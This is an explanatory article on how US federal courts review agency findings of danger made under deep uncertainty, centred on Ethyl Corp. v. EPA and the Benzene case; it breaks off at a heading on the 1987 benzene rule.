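# Judicial review of agency risk findings made under deep uncertainty

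## How federal courts review an agency's finding that something is dangerous

In the United States, Congress often leaves it to a federal agency to decide whether a product, substance or activity is dangerous enough to restrict. A risk finding is the agency's formal determination that it meets the test Congress wrote. People who object can usually challenge the finding in federal court. The judges decide whether the agency acted lawfully in making the finding, not whether the product, substance or activity is dangerous. This gets hard when the agency had to act before anyone could measure the danger, because nobody can check the finding against the facts.

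Most of the basic rules come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which sets default procedures for agencies and default tests for courts. Congress can replace either in a particular statute, and it often has in health and environmental law.

### The path of one finding

In a hypothetical case, a statute lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban any industrial chemical whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Congress used that phrase for fuel additives in the Clean Air Act of 1970. A manufacturer starts selling a new solvent that nobody has tested on people or animals. A closely related chemical gives rats liver tumours at high doses, and EPA's scientists suspect that the solvent does too.

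Under the APA's ordinary rulemaking procedure, EPA must publish a proposed ban, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. The manufacturer will criticize the rat study, and an environmental group may submit exposure data. These comments and the studies and analyses EPA had before it make up the administrative record. The court normally reviews only that record and does not hold a trial with new expert witnesses.

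Judges also hold the agency to the reasons it gave at the time. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that courts may not supply a justification the agency never offered. If EPA relied on rat studies without explaining why they are a fair guide to risks in people, its lawyers cannot add that explanation later in court.

A manufacturer that sues must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. This is easy for a company that has lost a product and often harder for a citizen who wanted a stricter rule. The agency action must also be final. According to the Congressional Research Service, an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow from the decision. A press release may fail this test, and so may a recommendation to the President, who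 is not an "agency" under the APA.

By default, a challenger must sue in federal district court within six years of being injured by the agency's action. Many statutes instead require challengers to file directly in a court of appeals within a much shorter period, such as sixty days under the Clean Air Act.

An agency can also make a risk finding in an order against a single company, often without any public comment, and a court can review that finding too. When an agency declines to act, courts can compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but they presume that a decision not to take enforcement action against someone is up to the agency.

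### What section 706 asks of the court

Section 706 of the APA, codified as *Scope of review* (2011), sets out the tests. It requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law" and lists the grounds on which the court must "hold unlawful and set aside" what an agency did. Some grounds are straightforward, such as that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure. The two that courts mainly use to review factual findings are less straightforward.

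Arbitrary-and-capricious review covers most factual and policy decisions, including those in ordinary rulemaking. The court asks whether the agency's action was reasonable and reasonably explained. In the words of the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, there must be a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." Judges are not supposed to substitute their own view of the evidence, such as a rat study, for the agency's.

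The substantial-evidence test applies when an agency decides after a formal, trial-like hearing, or when a particular statute requires it, as the one governing workplace safety standards does. Despite its name, the test requires only evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, and a reasonable person could often accept either side's. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this test and the arbitrary-or-capricious test demand the same amount of factual support. Other judges have thought the substantial-evidence test somewhat stricter, so lawyers still argue over which one applies.

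### Upheld, sent back or set aside

If the court upholds the finding, the ban stands. Otherwise, the court normally sends the matter back to the agency, which is called remand. If EPA lost because its explanation was inadequate, it can often reach the same result again with better reasons. If the court held that the statute does not cover the solvent, only Congress or a higher court can change that.

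A court that remands usually also vacates, nullifying the agency's action. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) distinguishes vacatur from an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it. A challenger seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, a harm that no other remedy would cure and that the order would serve the public interest, but one seeking vacatur need only prove that the agency acted unlawfully.

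Sometimes courts remand without vacatur, leaving the flawed rule in force while the agency repairs it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the APA allows this, but lower courts generally accept it in limited circumstances. The D.C. Circuit weighs the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption vacatur would cause. If a court vacates a ban on a solvent, for example, people breathe the solvent while EPA redoes its work, but if the ban stays in force, the manufacturer loses sales to a rule that the court has found defective. Courts face the same choice before they finally decide a case, when they can suspend the rule. The Supreme Court suspended an EPA air-pollution rule in 2024 because EPA had probably failed to answer an important comment.

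The reach of vacatur is now in dispute. Traditionally, when a court vacates a rule, the rule no longer applies to anyone, including people who never sued. In 2022 the Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that judges may disregard a rule only as it applies to the parties before them. Chief Justice John Roberts called this position "fairly radical" and said that D.C. Circuit judges vacate regulations routinely. But in 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Court sharply limited nationwide injunctions, and similar arguments could be used to limit vacatur.

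So far the lower courts have mostly kept to the old practice. In *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026), a case about surprise medical bills, the full Fifth Circuit treated vacatur as the default remedy. It dismissed a warning of practical chaos, saying that the APA "does not embrace a too-big-to-vacate principle". Judge James Ho agreed only because precedent required it. In November 2026 the Justice Department took the surprise-billing dispute to the Supreme Court. It argued that judges should be able to block a rule only for those who sued, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026).

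If the government wins, the solvent's maker could escape the ban while its competitors remained subject to it, perhaps for years. But Ho himself wrote that vacating an order against one company is "uncontroversial", since the relief goes to the party that asked for it.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Many kinds of uncertainty cause courts no special trouble. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 workers who handled an older chemical developed a liver disease, compared with 10 of 10,000 similar workers who did not handle it. The excess is 30 cases per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 44. Studying more workers would narrow that interval. An agency can get such a number wrong, but everyone agrees on what it measures and how to improve the estimate.

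In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for chances that people can calculate, either from the structure of the thing, as with dice, or from a long run of similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to be grouped with similar cases. People still have to make estimates in those situations, but they have no valid way to measure the odds.

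Decision analysts later broke Knight's idea into parts. For risk findings, deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the range of outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation gave a similar definition in 2003, but their third item was how to value the outcomes. When an agency has to value outcomes, that is better treated as a policy choice than as a gap in knowledge.

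The solvent fits the definition. Suppose the related chemical gave tumours to an extra 20% of rats at a dose 10,000 times what a factory's neighbours would breathe. If risk falls in proportion to dose, each neighbour's added chance of a tumour is 0.20 divided by 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, which makes about 20 tumours among a million neighbours. If instead the body repairs the damage below some threshold dose, there may be none. The rat result is consistent with both possibilities, and giving another thousand rats the same high dose would only make the 20% figure more precise. The experiment also doesn't show whether the solvent acts like its relative, whether people react like rats, or whether the solvent does some other harm that nobody has thought to look for.

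Section 706 has no separate test for cases like this, so a court reviewing the solvent ban applies the same statutory language it would apply to the liver-disease study.

### Three judgments in one finding

When EPA writes that the solvent "will endanger" public health, the sentence looks like a single statement of fact. It actually rests on a legal judgment about what the statute means, a factual judgment about what is happening and what will happen, and a policy judgment about which way to err when the facts run out. Every risk finding has all of these in it, though with good data the policy part may be small. The questions about the solvent sort out roughly like this:

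| Question | Judgment | What the court does |
|---|---|---|
| Does "will endanger" demand proof that harm will occur, or is a serious risk of harm enough? | Legal | Decides for itself |
| Does a small chance of a very grave harm count as endangering? | Legal | Decides for itself |
| How much solvent do the factory's neighbours breathe? | Factual | Checks for reasonable support in the record |
| Will the solvent act in people as its relative acts in rats? | Factual (a prediction) | Checks for reasonable support, often with extra latitude |
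| If two dose curves fit equally well, should EPA plan for the one that predicts tumours? | Policy | Checks that the statute leaves the choice to EPA and that EPA explained it |

No experiment available to EPA can answer the last question, although it is easily mistaken for a scientific one. EPA risks banning a harmless product if it assumes the harmful curve, and risks about 20 tumours if it assumes the threshold. Which mistake is worse depends on how one values health against the solvent's usefulness, and on what Congress said about that, if anything.

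For forty years, Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, blurred the line between the legal and policy rows. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the point in the statute, and if so, the court followed the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading so long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the words differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists the assumptions behind this rule: that Congress leaves the choice of meaning to the agency when it leaves a statute ambiguous, that agencies know their own statutes better than courts do, and that agencies answer to voters, at least indirectly, when they make policy. Under Chevron, EPA could have read "will endanger" to include a serious risk,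 and a court that found the phrase ambiguous would have asked only whether that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024, when it held in *Loper Bright* that judges must find a statute's best reading themselves.

Whether a court classifies a question as one of law, fact or policy has mattered more since 2024, because agencies no longer get the latitude on law that they still get on facts and policy. But agencies had reasons to slant that classification long before then. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that they routinely present policy choices as scientific results, partly because judges are reluctant to second-guess science. EPA could do this with the solvent by reporting "2 in 100,000" and disclosing the choice of curve only in an appendix.

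Former government officials disagree about how cleanly science can be separated from law and policy. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025), George Gray, a former EPA science adviser, wanted agencies to be explicit about which parts of a risk assessment are science, law, "science policy" or plain policy. He pointed out that there is no agreed definition of an acceptable risk, and that the real dispute is over how closely judges will examine the calculations. Howard Shelanski, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called the boundary between law and policy "fuzzy". Using the example of coal dust and the lung disease silicosis, he suggested that the number of cases associated with a given concentration of dust is a question of science, while the level that counts as "dangerous" is a question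 of policy.

An agency seems to be free to decide how much risk counts as dangerous, as long as Congress has left that level open. But if the statute uses the word "dangerous," a manufacturer will argue that its meaning is a question of law, and a court that agrees will answer it without deferring to the agency. The same argument applies to "endanger."

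## Ethyl Corp. v. EPA and the precautionary reading of "endanger"

The leading case on what "endanger" means concerned lead in gasoline. From 1923 refiners added lead compounds to gasoline to prevent engine knock. By the mid-1970s about 90% of American gasoline contained lead, and car exhaust accounted for about 90% of the lead in the country's air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. But people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, and nobody could show directly how much harm the exhaust was doing.

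Section 211(c)(1)(A) of the Clean Air Act let EPA's Administrator restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA proposed limits on lead in 1972. Critics attacked its attempt to calculate a safe level of lead in air, so EPA abandoned the calculation and proposed the limits again in January 1973. It now argued that exhaust added to a total lead intake that was already too high for many people, and that exhaust was the easiest part to cut. In October, on an environmental group's motion, the D.C. Circuit gave EPA thirty days to decide. EPA issued the final rule on 28 November 1973, requiring refiners to reduce lead in steps, over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Administrator's stated reason was that lead emissions "present a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children.

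Ethyl Corporation, other makers of lead additives, and refiners sued, and a three-judge panel ruled for them two to one. Judge Malcolm Wilkey's majority opinion (*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) held that the statute required factual proof that exhaust lead caused a significant health hazard. It also held that EPA's evidence was too weak in any case. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) described the ruling as a great impediment to public health regulation because "it demands a high quantum of proof".

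The full court then voted 6–3 to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule 5–4. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented from the panel's ruling, wrote for the majority. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) found in the opinions the "entire gamut of judicial responses" to precautionary regulation. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

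### Wright's reading of the statute

The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright replied that, in ordinary English, to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, even if the harm never comes. A hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away. Under this precautionary reading, a statute that lets an agency act against danger lets it act on a significant risk of harm without first proving the harm.

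Wright found support for his reading of "endanger" in section 108, which starts the process of setting national air-quality standards. That section covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, which Wright took to mean actual harm. Congress used a different word for fuel additives, so it presumably meant something different.

Ethyl's fallback argument was that harm must at least be "probable". Wright admitted that Webster's supported this reading, since it defined "endanger" in terms of "probable harm", but he rejected the test in favour of weighing the probability of a harm against its severity.

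Wright reasoned that the Administrator had to judge which risks were significant, and that facts alone could not settle the question. The drafting history supported this view. The House had passed a bill that let EPA act only on "specific findings" drawn from medical and scientific evidence, but the final Act required EPA only to consider that evidence. Wright concluded that the Administrator could rely on suspected relationships between facts, on trends, and on "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

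The last part of the argument was that an agency required to wait for certainty might be able to act only after the damage was done. Lead emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet been exposed to them for a lifetime. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give people large doses to get results sooner.

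This explains why EPA might lack proof even if lead was doing harm, but it gives no reason to think that it was. One could say much the same about a harmless additive that everyone had started breathing 15 years earlier. So even under the precautionary reading, EPA still needs evidence to distinguish the two cases.

Wright also had to decide whether lead from exhaust must be dangerous by itself before EPA could regulate it, as Ethyl argued. Wright imagined a person whose blood lead level is 30 from air and another 30 from food (in micrograms per 100 grams of blood, the unit used for blood lead below). Neither amount is dangerous alone, but 60 is. On Ethyl's reading, EPA could not regulate the lead in air, and by the same logic nobody could regulate the lead in food. Wright held that EPA could consider the total, as long as exhaust contributed significantly to it.

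### Trading probability against severity

Wright replaced Ethyl's "probable" with a definition of danger as made up of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". Both a small chance of grave harm and a large chance of lesser harm can endanger the public.

Suppose that one additive has a 60% chance of poisoning 200 people and another has a 1% chance of poisoning 12,000. Each has an expected 120 victims (0.60 × 200 and 0.01 × 12,000). EPA could restrict only the first additive under Ethyl's test, because only its harm is more likely than not, but could find that both endanger the public under Wright's approach.

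Wright went further and said that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, if a 10% chance is enough when 1,000 people would be poisoned, a 1% chance is enough when 10,000 would be. The required probability is *k*/*h*, where *h* is the size of the harm and *k* is a constant (here 100 expected victims).

The court never gave a value for *k*. Wright wrote that it "need not decide" how remote a harm could be, because EPA had found a significant risk of a severe harm, which was enough. He did say that the trade-off has "reasonable limits", citing an earlier case in which the court had found the worst class of nuclear reactor accident so improbable that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental impact statement. Conversely, even a harm that is certain to occur might be too trivial to justify a national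 rule. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

The formula also requires a probability, and EPA never estimated one for widespread lead poisoning. The court therefore approved a qualitative judgment that the risk was "significant", and the formula is best read as an explanation of why "probable" is the wrong test.

### Reserve Mining and the choice of remedy

Wright's main precedent was *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, a 1975 Eighth Circuit decision. Reserve Mining processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped the waste into Lake Superior, where several communities got their drinking water. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos. Workers who inhaled asbestos had higher rates of gastrointestinal cancer, and one theory was that they had swallowed some of the fibres they inhaled. If so, drinking the fibres might be dangerous too.

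The evidence for this was weak. According to Wright, researchers had looked for the fibres in long-time residents who drank the water and found none, and animal studies left it unclear whether swallowed fibres could move from the stomach into the rest of the body. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless held that the dumping was "endangering" health under the federal water pollution statute, because an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" raised a reasonable medical concern.

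In Reserve Mining, the Eighth Circuit did not uphold the trial judge's order to close the plant immediately. Because the probability of harm was low, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping in the lake. It called for faster action on the plant's air emissions, where the evidence of danger was stronger. A potential threat was therefore enough to justify a remedy, but the weakness of the evidence affected how fast the company had to comply. Wright saw a parallel in EPA's rule, which phased lead down over several years rather than banning it.

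*Reserve Mining* is a less independent authority than it looks, because the Eighth Circuit took much of its reading of "endangering" from Wright's own dissent to the 1975 panel ruling, and Wright then cited the Eighth Circuit for it. The Eighth Circuit was also reviewing an injunction, so it could adjust the remedy to the probability of harm itself. A court reviewing an agency's rule has much less room to do that and must mostly rely on the agency to have chosen a proportionate measure.

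### Wilkey's case against the precautionary reading

Wilkey's dissent, which two other judges joined, began from the fact that cars had been burning leaded gasoline for fifty years. He argued that the best evidence of what an ongoing exposure will do is what it has already done, whether in ordinary use or in the laboratory. On this view, calling the harm "potential" can't excuse a lack of observed harm, because if exhaust had been hurting people for decades, someone should have been able to show it.

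He also denied that assessing risks can be separated from finding facts: "All true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else." He said professional gamblers would smile at any other theory. He argued that an Administrator who goes beyond the facts is playing a hunch, and that Congress had asked for a professional assessment of risk.

Wilkey's reading of the statute was less extreme than Ethyl's. He agreed that EPA could take other sources of lead into account, but he wanted it to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. Otherwise, he reasoned, reducing lead in exhaust would do no good. He also argued from the text. Other sections of the Act covered pollutants that the Administrator found harmful "in his judgment", but section 211 omitted those words and required EPA to consider "all relevant medical and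 scientific evidence". In the House debate, the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill had said that the government could ban lead if it had "proven this by facts".

Fifty years of use without proof of harm is a good argument, but emissions had been at their current level for a much shorter time. Researchers had also produced nearly all the relevant evidence in the previous five years, so the lack of proof was partly due to a lack of research. The House debate is weak support because the chairman was describing the "specific findings" clause, which Congress later removed.

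The panel had held that EPA misread the statute, but by 1976 Wilkey had retreated somewhat on the law. In his dissent he wrote that the disagreement over the legal standard "reduces itself to semantics", and that "significant risk of harm" was an acceptable test if properly interpreted. He still insisted on a scientifically demonstrated chain from the gas tank to the bloodstream. Judge George MacKinnon, the fourth dissenter, took a middle position. He agreed that the section gave EPA "strong precautionary powers" but would have required the danger to have a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact".

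### What EPA knew about lead

EPA treated a blood lead level of 40 as a warning sign. Clear symptoms of poisoning usually appeared at 80 to 100, but sometimes at 50 to 60. EPA admitted that 40 was not a sharp line between health and disease, but said that preventing exposures that pushed people above that level was "prudent."

Many children had blood lead levels above 40 micrograms per 100 grams, including perhaps a quarter of preschool children in substandard housing. The manufacturers did not dispute this but blamed lead paint. For adults the evidence was much weaker. In the Seven Cities Study, a survey of air and blood lead that EPA helped fund, at most three of 1,935 people reached 40. EPA relied instead on studies of people who spent their days near traffic, such as police officers, parking attendants and service station workers.

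Wright defended this choice by saying that heavily exposed workers give early warning of what may happen to everyone else. Wilkey replied that EPA had never given this reason, and that a court may not supply one. Wright thought EPA had no need to explain, because these workers breathed the same air as the public, only for longer. Wilkey seems to have had the stronger argument, because EPA had left a large and inconvenient survey out of its table of adult blood lead levels without saying why.

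EPA then had to show that lead in the air reached the blood in significant amounts, and it started with a calculation. In an earlier experiment, a man who absorbed about 60 micrograms of lead a day had reached a blood level of 40. An adult who ate 300 micrograms a day and absorbed a tenth of it would get 30 micrograms from food. If he also breathed 20 cubic metres of air a day containing 5 micrograms per cubic metre, as in parts of some large cities, and absorbed 30% of that lead, he would get another 30 micrograms (20 × 5 × 0.30). His total would be 60 micrograms a day, about the same as the man in the experiment.

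The main studies that EPA used to test this link were uneven:

| Study | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Cities Study | Cities with more lead in the air did not have significantly more lead in residents' blood, but city dwellers consistently had more than suburbanites | Researchers did not control for lead in food |
| Women living near highways | Average blood level of 23.1 at 3.7 metres from the road, and about 17.5 at 38 and 122 metres | No difference in a second neighbourhood, where the nearest group lived 33.5 metres away |
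| Prisoners in a sealed chamber | Blood levels rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks at 10.9 micrograms per cubic metre, and from 19 to 25 in 11 weeks at 3.2 | The higher dose was twice that of the most polluted cities, and the particles differed from exhaust |
| Isotope tracing | At 2 micrograms per cubic metre, about 28% of blood lead came from the air | Only two subjects |

Wilkey's sharpest criticism was that EPA treated diet inconsistently when it interpreted the surveys. EPA dismissed the comparison between cities because people in different cities eat different food, but it accepted the comparison between city and suburb, as if people in Harlem and in wealthy Scarsdale ate the same things. Wright answered that the survey itself had drawn this distinction, and that the lead content of food may depend more on where it is grown than on its price.

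Even if Wilkey was right about this, his criticism doesn't apply to the two experiments. The prisoners and their control group ate the same diet, and the isotope researchers could tell lead in food from lead in air. EPA's calculation also closely predicted the isotope researchers' result: at 2 micrograms per cubic metre, a person absorbs 12 micrograms from the air and 30 from food, so the air's share is 12/42, or 29%. The experiments were small, but they're good evidence that airborne lead gets into the blood in quantity, and weaker evidence that it raised many adults' blood lead above 40.

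EPA's other concern was lead in dust. Lead from exhaust settles on the ground, and about half of children aged one to three eat things that are not food, including dirt. Street dust in residential parts of cities averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200. In Newark, children who lived within 100 feet of busy roads had more lead in their blood than those who lived farther away.

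No study had traced lead from car exhaust into children, however, and EPA called the idea that they swallowed it in dust a "hypothesis". An Ethyl scientist tested eight children for a form of lead more common in dust than in paint and found no sign that they had eaten dust. EPA objected that he had not measured how much of this lead they got from food and air. Wilkey countered that toddlers who eat dirt do not usually play in heavy traffic. Wright accepted the hypothesis as reasonable, but only as secondary support for the rule.

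The two sides also disagreed about what other experts thought. Wilkey quoted letters from several government departments criticising EPA's earlier drafts, and complained that some studies in the final version had arrived too late for real public comment. Wright replied that the health department had since come to support the rule, provided refiners did not replace lead with something worse, and that independent scientists who commented had favoured the rule by about two to one.

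Wright asked only whether EPA's conclusion had a rational basis in the evidence as a whole, not whether the evidence proved it right. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and he thought one could find support in it for "virtually any inference". He said that the court might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead on the same record. The judges in the majority disagreed about how closely courts should examine technical evidence, and Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal wrote separately on the question.

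### What happened to blood lead levels

Later surveys provided much clearer evidence. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which tests the blood of a representative sample of Americans, found that the average blood lead level fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter. The decline closely followed the fall in refiners' use of lead. In 1985 EPA issued another rule that, as Judge Silberman wrote in a later D.C. Circuit case, "significantly reduced" the lead allowed in gasoline. By 1988–1991 the average blood lead level was 2.8.

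Exhaust was clearly a major source of lead, though gasoline does not explain the whole decline, since food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during these years. Wilkey had cited an estimate that lead in the air explained only 3% of the difference in blood lead between city and suburb, which is hard to reconcile with the decline after refiners cut back. Doctors also now worry about children with blood lead levels far below 40. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used 3.5 since 2021 to identify children with unusually high exposure.

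EPA was right about lead and, if anything, too cautious in its claims. That doesn't settle whether the court was right about the law, because the judges had to assess what EPA knew in 1973. One success is also weak evidence of how often precautionary findings turn out to be correct.

### How far the majority relied on deference

In his opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Wright wrote that EPA's interpretation of "will endanger" was "the correct one", and he argued for it from the meaning of "endanger", the other sections of the Act and *Reserve Mining*. The summary printed ahead of the opinion gives the impression that deference decided the case. It states that the Administrator's interpretation is "entitled to great deference", a phrase that does not appear in Wright's opinion, and that the court found nothing in the text or the legislative history to fault it.

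Wright used deference mainly as a fallback in his statutory argument. In one footnote he said that even if the judges had not fully agreed with EPA's interpretation, they would have owed it "considerable deference". He cited a 1975 Supreme Court decision that had accepted EPA's reading of another part of the Act as "sufficiently reasonable". In another footnote he added that deference is stronger when an agency is interpreting a new statute. His summary listed EPA's interpretation among his reasons, along with the plain meaning, the legislative history, the rest of the statute, the precedents and the maxim that courts read health laws generously.

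The court relied on its own reading of the statute to hold that "endanger" does not require actual harm. It gave EPA's view more weight on how much risk is enough. Wright said he agreed with EPA that a "significant" risk qualifies, but he declined to set a lower limit, explaining that "we accept the Administrator's determination" on the point. This difference matters for the case's standing since *Loper Bright*. Wright also deferred to EPA on the evidence, but that deference came from arbitrary-and-capricious review.

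### The 1977 amendment

A year later, Congress rewrote the test in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, which let EPA restrict a fuel additive if "in the judgment of the Administrator" its emissions contributed to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public health or welfare". Congress put similar wording into other parts of the Act, including the sections on new cars and national air-quality standards. The House committee said it wanted to "emphasize the preventive or precautionary nature of the act", and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court said that Congress had made the change to approve the *Ethyl* decision.

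The new wording addressed much of Wilkey's textual argument. He had complained that section 211 did not refer to the Administrator's judgment, and now it did. Because an additive now only had to contribute to dangerous pollution, EPA no longer had to show that the additive's own share caused a significant hazard. Wright's contrast between sections 211 and 108 no longer held, since both now used the same test. Congress did not say how probable or how severe a harm must be before an agency can reasonably anticipate danger.

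## The Benzene case and the duty to show that a risk is significant

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court took up a similar problem under a different statute and put a heavier burden on the agency in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical found in gasoline and many solvents, and by 1977 both sides accepted that workers who breathed a lot of it were more likely to get leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that sets workplace limits, allowed an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) over a working day. It wanted to cut this to 1 ppm but had very little evidence about benzene's effects at or below 10 ppm.

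At two Ohio plants, government researchers had found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases, but nobody knew how much benzene those workers had breathed in the 1940s. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, offered evidence of extra leukaemia at low exposures. Dow's researchers found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But the researchers thought that other chemicals might have caused the deaths, and they had found no leukaemia deaths among workers who breathed much more benzene.

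Under OSHA's standing policy, if a substance caused cancer and nobody had demonstrated a safe level, the agency assumed that there was none and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. It therefore asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost about $266 million for equipment, up to $205 million in other first-year costs, and $34 million a year after that, and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected his estimate but offered none of its own, saying only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

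### The threshold finding

The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four, but the five did not agree on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined all of his opinion, and Justice Lewis Powell joined most of it. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule on the ground that Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how much money a statistical life is worth.

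OSHA relied on a provision telling it to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee suffers material harm. Stevens started from the statute's definition of a standard, a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that OSHA has no need to make a workplace safe unless it is unsafe now, and that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The statute therefore imposes a significant-risk requirement. Before OSHA sets a limit, it must find that workers face a significant risk that the new limit would reduce.

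Stevens also worried about how far OSHA's policy would reach. A government list included 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, and OSHA could have imposed the lowest feasible limit on every one it judged to be a proven carcinogen, however small the risk. He also pointed out that OSHA didn't follow its own theory consistently, because it had excused workplaces below 0.5 ppm from monitoring and medical examinations, largely because the benefit was too small to justify the cost.

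OSHA had in effect required industry to prove that a safe level existed. In a part of the opinion that Powell did not join, Stevens placed the burden of proof on OSHA. The agency had to show, with substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. Stevens explained that the proponent of a rule ordinarily carries the burden, and that Congress knows how to reverse it, as it did when it made pesticide manufacturers prove that their products are safe.

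OSHA has to show that the risk is probably significant, but it doesn't have to show that any given worker will probably be harmed. For example, if a worker has a one in a thousand chance of dying from benzene, OSHA only has to show that the chance is probably that large, even though the worker will almost certainly not die from it.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Stevens gave two examples to illustrate significance. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but if regularly inhaling gasoline vapours that are 2% benzene carries a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide in the first instance where between these a risk becomes significant, and accepted that the decision would rest largely on policy. He wrote that the requirement to find a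 significant risk was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability.

The millionfold gap between the markers is misleading because the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from a habit. Someone who takes ten drinks of water a day for 70 years takes about 255,000 drinks. At a risk of one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 3,900, only about four times smaller than the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. The markers are therefore a poor guide to when a risk becomes significant.

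Stevens also let OSHA use "conservative assumptions" about carcinogens, "risking error on the side of overprotection", as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. OSHA could therefore still choose whichever of two plausible dose curves implied the higher risk. But it had to use the curve to decide how large the risk was, and in 1978 it had used its assumption to avoid that question.

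OSHA might even have won by relying on the industry witness's own estimate of two deaths every six years. That rate is 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or 1 in 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 workers he considered. Many of them breathed well under 10 ppm, so the risk at 10 ppm would have been higher. Stevens acknowledged that OSHA might have considered two deaths every six years significant, but OSHA had never made that finding, and the Court would not make it for the agency.

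### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the plurality had invented the requirement. Congress routinely puts "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, and the Court had never before used those words to override a specific command like the one on toxic substances. This is a strong textual point, especially since the congressional debates on risk-free workplaces never mentioned the definition containing those words.

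Marshall's larger objection was that the rule put "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". Leukaemia can appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, few employers had kept measurements, and the 10 ppm limit dated only from 1971. Nobody could have produced good evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm for years, and workers would go on breathing benzene in the meantime. He argued that any number OSHA produced would rest on arbitrary assumptions, and the industry witness had called his own estimate "slightly better than a guess". The agency would therefore have to do nothing or "deceive the public".

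Stevens answered that OSHA had not shown it was unable to estimate the risk, and that it had declined to do so partly because it thought any risk was enough to justify regulation. He added that OSHA could set a moderate limit, require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below it, and tighten the limit if the tests found problems. That would work for blood disorders that show up early in tests, but much less well for a cancer that may take 20 years to appear.

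Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but thought it could rely on expert opinion where no known method gives a reasonable number. So five justices, Powell and the four dissenters, would have let OSHA regulate a risk it could not quantify. Marshall's objection is therefore strongest against the burden of showing that a significant risk is more likely than not. Under deep uncertainty, an agency may be unable to say honestly whether the probability is above 50%, and it then loses because it bears the burden.

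### The 1987 benzene rule

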